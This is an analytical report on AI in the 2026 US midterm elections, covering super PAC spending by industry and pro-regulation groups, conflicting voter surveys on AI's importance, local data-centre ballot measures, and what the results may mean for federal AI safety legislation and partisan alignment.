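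The midterms were the first general election in which groups on both sides of the argument about AI spent heavily. They worked mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts the groups' spending at $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from groups close to the industry and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules.

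| Group | Main funders | What it wants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Anna Brockman | One federal law that overrides state rules | Lost all three of its competitive general-election races; won in safe seats and in one Florida district |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its non-profit arm | Binding rules for leading AI companies, with support from both parties | Its four Democrats won; four of its five Republicans lost |
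| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make the AI industry's money a political liability | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The industry did not lose for lack of money. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, notes that Leading the Future announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, and Gage found that it finished with more than $20 million unspent. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

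But party explains most of these results at least as well as money does. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House. All three Leading the Future candidates who lost competitive races were Republicans. Public First did well with Democrats and badly with Republicans, although it gave both the same sort of help. In Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican, the Democrat won.

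Gage counts eleven defeats among the eleven candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed, but this includes Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten different candidates were Republicans. If each Republican in a close race had an 85% chance of losing that year, and the spending made no difference, the chance of all nine losing would be 0.85⁹, or about 23%. The true chance would be higher, because a national swing affects many races together. Gage also warns that the effects of the money and the national swing are hard to separate.

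The record provides even less evidence about whether voters accept the case for existential risk, because a group that wants rules for superintelligence can help win a race fought over data centers without anyone mentioning superintelligence. In South Carolina, where Leading the Future's network spent at least $3.2 million supporting Darline Graham for the Senate, her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Husted "the face of data centers".

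### Whether AI decided votes

Surveys of voters differed widely on how much AI had mattered. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares NBC News exit polling, the AP Voter Poll, and an online survey by TrueDot.ai that OpenAI paid for. Mills reports a fourth survey, by the Republican polling firm Cygnal.

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, in Lundry | How important AI and data centres were to a person's vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major |
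| AP Voter Poll, in Lundry | How important AI data centres were | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot.ai, in Lundry | The single most important issue | 3% data centres |
| Cygnal, in Mills | What drove a person's vote | 1% AI |

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) based its headline on the exit poll, which let voters call any number of issues a major factor. In NBC's poll, 90% called government corruption a major factor and 89% the cost of living. The war in Iran and immigration enforcement also ranked well ahead of AI.

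TrueDot's survey included an experiment on question wording. It asked a random half of its 1,952 registered voters how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported an influence. The 24-point gap has a margin of error of about four points, so the wording changed the answer. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the random assignment makes this comparison hard to dismiss.

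Voters were much less ambivalent when they could vote on data centres directly. Lundry counts 47 local measures in ten states, of which the side favouring restrictions won 46. (Mills counts 40 of 41.) The restrictive side averaged 76% on measures that used the words "data center" and 64% on those that didn't. Specific projects that residents could picture lost heavily, while procedural rules that never mentioned data centres won only narrowly on average.

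These votes fit the research on campaigns fairly well. Local measures have no party label, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities opposed building data centres in their own communities, including 62% of Republicans, according to Lundry. But the measures drew only about 260,000 votes in total, from places where someone had already cared enough to put the question on the ballot.

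The votes were also mostly about something other than advanced AI. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI. Lundry thinks data centres were the one part of the rising cost of living that people could see and vote against. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at a Newsweek event that voters were less angry about any one use of AI than about a world that seemed to be "spinning faster" and out of their control.

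Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, add that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy, corruption and the feeling that government serves the wealthy. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

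WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, calls AI a "newly prominent issue" and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. This need not contradict Hashim's view, because an issue can appear widely in campaign advertisements without changing many votes. WilmerHale also sells advice to companies facing investigation, so it has some reason to stress how much is about to change.

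### How policy can change when few minds do

Politicians act on what they think voters will reward or punish, and they can be wrong. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexicans about a proposal before the state legislature and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted, even though the constituents had not changed their minds.

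The midterms may have taught members of Congress something similar. Before the election, a senator who privately favoured safety tests might have believed that industry groups would spend millions against her and that she would lose two points as a result. After seeing those groups defeated, she might expect to lose only half a point and vote for the tests. Hashim expects this to happen, because members will fear the industry's money less. He thinks tough standards and mandatory testing of the most powerful models could pass within months, though the president would still have to sign the bill.

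Mamo pointed out that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, became more sceptical of data centres as election day approached. He took this as a sign of public pressure, but admitted that he had not seen the governors' private polling. Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) cites a count by the news site Semafor of more than 130 races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes hard-line positions on data centres among the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

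Politicians then interpret the result in ways that suit them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, argues that voters backed guardrails for AI and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). The surveys support only part of this. AI came last in Cygnal's list of what drove people's votes, but respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. Voters seem willing to accept regulation even if they didn't vote to get it. But if enough politicians believe that voters demanded rules for AI, they could pass a law even if that belief is wrong.

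A law that comes about this way may not be the one AI safety advocates want. A legislator who has learned that voters dislike data centres can satisfy them with a moratorium on construction. This might slow AI development by limiting computing power, or it might move the buildings to another state or country, but it would not require anyone to test a model before release. The advocates' influence may therefore depend less on making AI a more prominent issue than on having a bill ready when politicians want to be seen to act.

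### Backlash and partisan division

Successful campaigns can also create opponents. Mamo doubted that the local votes amounted to a national mandate, because some parts of the country want the investment that data centres bring. If a town lost jobs because of a moratorium, its residents might blame the campaigners, including those whose real concern was superintelligence. Leading the Future has said it is committed for several elections and is looking to 2028. Irwin and colleagues expect voters to judge by then whether the politicians they elected have done anything about AI.

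A more immediate risk is that AI safety becomes more closely linked to the Democratic Party. Public First backed candidates from both parties because it wanted both to adopt the issue, but only one of its Republicans, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, won. Republicans who supported safety rules may conclude that their support gained them nothing. If voters then come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Kalla and Broockman's results suggest that arguments will persuade fewer people, because many will take their view from their party.

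The parties are not yet deeply divided over AI. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes how the backlash against AI has brought together figures from the left and right. Among the local officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed, Republican support for regulation rose from 43% to 68% between 2022 and 2023, and Democratic support rose from 75% to 84%. Officials from the two parties had similar expectations of AI's effects and differed more over what the government should do. An advocate speaking to Republicans may therefore need to spend less time on the danger and more on why a particular rule wouldn't create the bureaucracy they dislike.

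Advocates need those Republicans even after a Democratic landslide. WilmerHale counts 55 Democratic senators and 256 representatives. If President Trump vetoed a safety bill, Democrats voting together would still need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives to override him.
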